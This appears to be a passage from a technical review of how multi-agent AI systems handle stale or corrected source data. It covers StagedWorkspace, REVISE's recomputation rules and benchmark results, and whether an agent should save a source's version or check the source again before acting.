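After each batch of edits, StagedWorkspace recomputes the hashes. If a file's hash has changed, the system marks the parsed copy as stale and parses the file again. It reuses the other copies.

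The workspace also keeps a set of accepted files and a journal of proposed changes. Each journal entry records who made the change, which file it affects and the hash of the version it started from. If the accepted file has changed since then, the system leaves the proposal for an agent or a person to resolve. Otherwise, the system can add the change to the accepted files after verification and approval, and can later undo it by applying the opposite change.

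For the delivery document, this would stop an agent that had started from the wrong version from overwriting the correction, and would mark the document's parsed copy as stale. But if A had saved its note as a file in the same workspace, the note would still count as current because its contents had not changed. StagedWorkspace has a predefined link between each parsed copy and its file, but no such link for a conclusion that an agent writes.

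Hua and colleagues compared agents that had both the original files and the parsed copies with agents that had only one of the two. They tested three models on each of two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro has questions about 697 US Treasury bulletins, and APEX-Agents has tasks in consulting, banking and law.

| Benchmark | Score with both | Gain over originals only | Gain over parsed copies only |
|---|---|---|---|
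| OfficeQA Pro | 57.8–64.7% | 8.3–12.1 points | 4.0–9.0 points |
| APEX-Agents | 42.1–47.8 | 1.0–4.0 points | 4.7–9.2 points |

In 57 tasks that involved editing files, letting agents see their changes before submitting raised the average score by 2.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the model.

These results show that agents benefit from having both forms of a file, but they provide little evidence about stale copies. File tracking was on in every comparison, and the OfficeQA Pro tasks did not involve editing files, so nothing in the tasks would have made the parsed copies outdated. A direct test would change a file partway through a task and compare agents with and without the warning.

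### Deciding which finished work is still valid

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, which can link a conclusion to what an agent read. It is designed for corrections that arrive while agents are still working. Each step in a job records the data fields it reads and the earlier steps whose results it uses. When a correction changes a field, the system finds every step that read the field, then every step that depends on those steps.

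Suppose the shop's agents are preparing several pages when the employee corrects the delivery time, which is in a field called delivery.days.

| Step | Progress | What it uses | What REVISE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise delivery terms | Finished | delivery.days | Recompute: repeats the step with 12 days |
| Write the help page | Running | The delivery summary | Cancel: stops the step, then repeats it |
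| Translate the help page | Waiting | The help page | Avoid: waits for the new page |
| Summarise return terms | Finished | returns.days | Reuse: keeps the result |
| Write the returns page | Running | The returns summary | Continue: lets the step finish |

The step that produced "within a week" read the old delivery time, so REVISE repeats that step regardless of how the summary is worded.

Reuse and Continue are only provisional, because a running step may read more fields or another correction may arrive. Before accepting a result, REVISE checks every change since the step began. For a result *x*, the rule is

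reuse(*x*) ⇒ valid(*x*) ∧ effectSafe(*x*)

Here valid(*x*) means that no correction affects what the step read and that the earlier steps it relied on are still current. The second condition, effectSafe(*x*), means that any action the step would take outside the job is still permitted. If REVISE cannot establish both, it repeats or blocks the step. Corrections must wait while REVISE checks and accepts a result, so none can take effect between the check and the acceptance.

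Qi and colleagues compared REVISE with restarting the whole job and with repeating everything from the first affected step. All 15,939 runs gave the same result as a full restart with the corrected data, although 15,000 of them came from one set of load tests.

| Measure | Full restart | Repeat from first affected step | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls, LangGraph application | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
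| Median time, LangGraph application | 719 ms | 711 ms | 669 ms |
| Model calls, LLMCompiler application, local corrections | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The time saved was small because many steps ran in parallel and the slowest sequence still had to finish. The savings also depended on how complete the record of reads was. In another test, REVISE repeated 50% of the work with a complete record, 82% with half the record and 100% with none. In the LLMCompiler tests, without a detailed record, it restarted the whole job in all 48 cases.

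An incomplete record therefore adds time but does not produce a wrong result, provided REVISE detects that the record is incomplete. If A opened the document by a route that REVISE did not observe, A's record could look complete and REVISE might reuse a wrong summary.

REVISE works only when the steps and their connections are known and the data is in named fields. External actions must wait for the final check. A wrapper that records the reads took 25 lines of code for LangGraph and 343 for LLMCompiler. An ordinary document has no named fields such as delivery.days, so an agent that reads the whole text depends on all of it. Correcting a spelling mistake would then invalidate the summary.

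Corrections during a job may also be uncommon. Qi and colleagues found that a later message waited while work continued in 118 of 5,825 recorded sessions with coding agents, and not all of those messages were corrections. The shop's employee might notice the mistake weeks after the agents had finished.

### Copies on the public web

The shop can correct its own help page, but it does not know who has used the page. A price comparison site may have copied the deadline, and a customer's assistant may have added it to a calendar. A web server can log visits, but not what visitors do with the page, and it has no way to send them a correction. Aire could send corrections only between services that both ran it and accepted each other's corrections.

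The comparison site has the opposite problem. It controls its copy but not the original, which the shop may change or delete without notice. The page's address usually leads only to the latest version, so the site may not be able to find out what it copied.

The mistake can also return to the shop. If one of the shop's agents later searches the web for the deadline, it may find the comparison site and treat it as independent confirmation. The deadlines on both pages come from the same wrong figure, but the shop's records don't link the two.

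### Saving the version or checking again

An agent can save the exact version of a source it read, or it can check the source again before acting. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a test that separates these two measures. An agent has a note that summarises a record from day 31. A newer record replaces that record on day 68, and the agent makes a decision on day 79. The note still links correctly to the record it came from, so the agent can learn of the replacement only by making a new request to the archive.

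| Purpose | Saved version | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a past action | Identifies what the agent relied on | Finds only the current source |
| Noticing a change before acting | Does not help alone | Works if the check reaches the original source |
| Finding copies after a correction | Works if every copy has a link | Does not help |
| Revising a conclusion after the source disappears | Works if the agent also saved the text | Does not help |

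Rechecking a record often depends on a saved link to its source. B could check A's note again just before publishing the deadline and find it unchanged. B would have to follow the note's link to the delivery document to discover the correction.

Saving the text of the source also helps. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which a memory had too little space for everything. On arithmetic problems, models could correct a mistake in 99–100% of cases if the memory had kept the source, and in none if it had kept only the conclusion. Keeping both was slightly worse for a small model, at 95%, because the old conclusion still misled it. For a web page, the saved text may be the only remaining copy of what the agent read.

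According to *MemShift* (2026), MIF is the only memory format that can record the version of a source document. The field is optional, and MIF has no rule for what should happen when the source changes.

A new version of the page does not necessarily make a conclusion based on it wrong, since the shop may only have corrected a spelling mistake. An agent that saved the passage it used can compare that passage instead of the whole page, which would avoid much of the unnecessary work that a changed hash can cause.

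The timing of the check also matters. Ding and colleagues describe a proposal that checks an action's conditions just before the action happens, as well as at approval, and stops the action if the conditions have changed. Even then, the source can change just after the check. REVISE avoids this by making corrections wait, but an agent can't make the owner of a public web page wait. An agent that relies on such a page should check it immediately before any action it cannot undo, and save the passage it found. If the page changes soon afterwards, the agent's operator can at least find the action and try to compensate for it.
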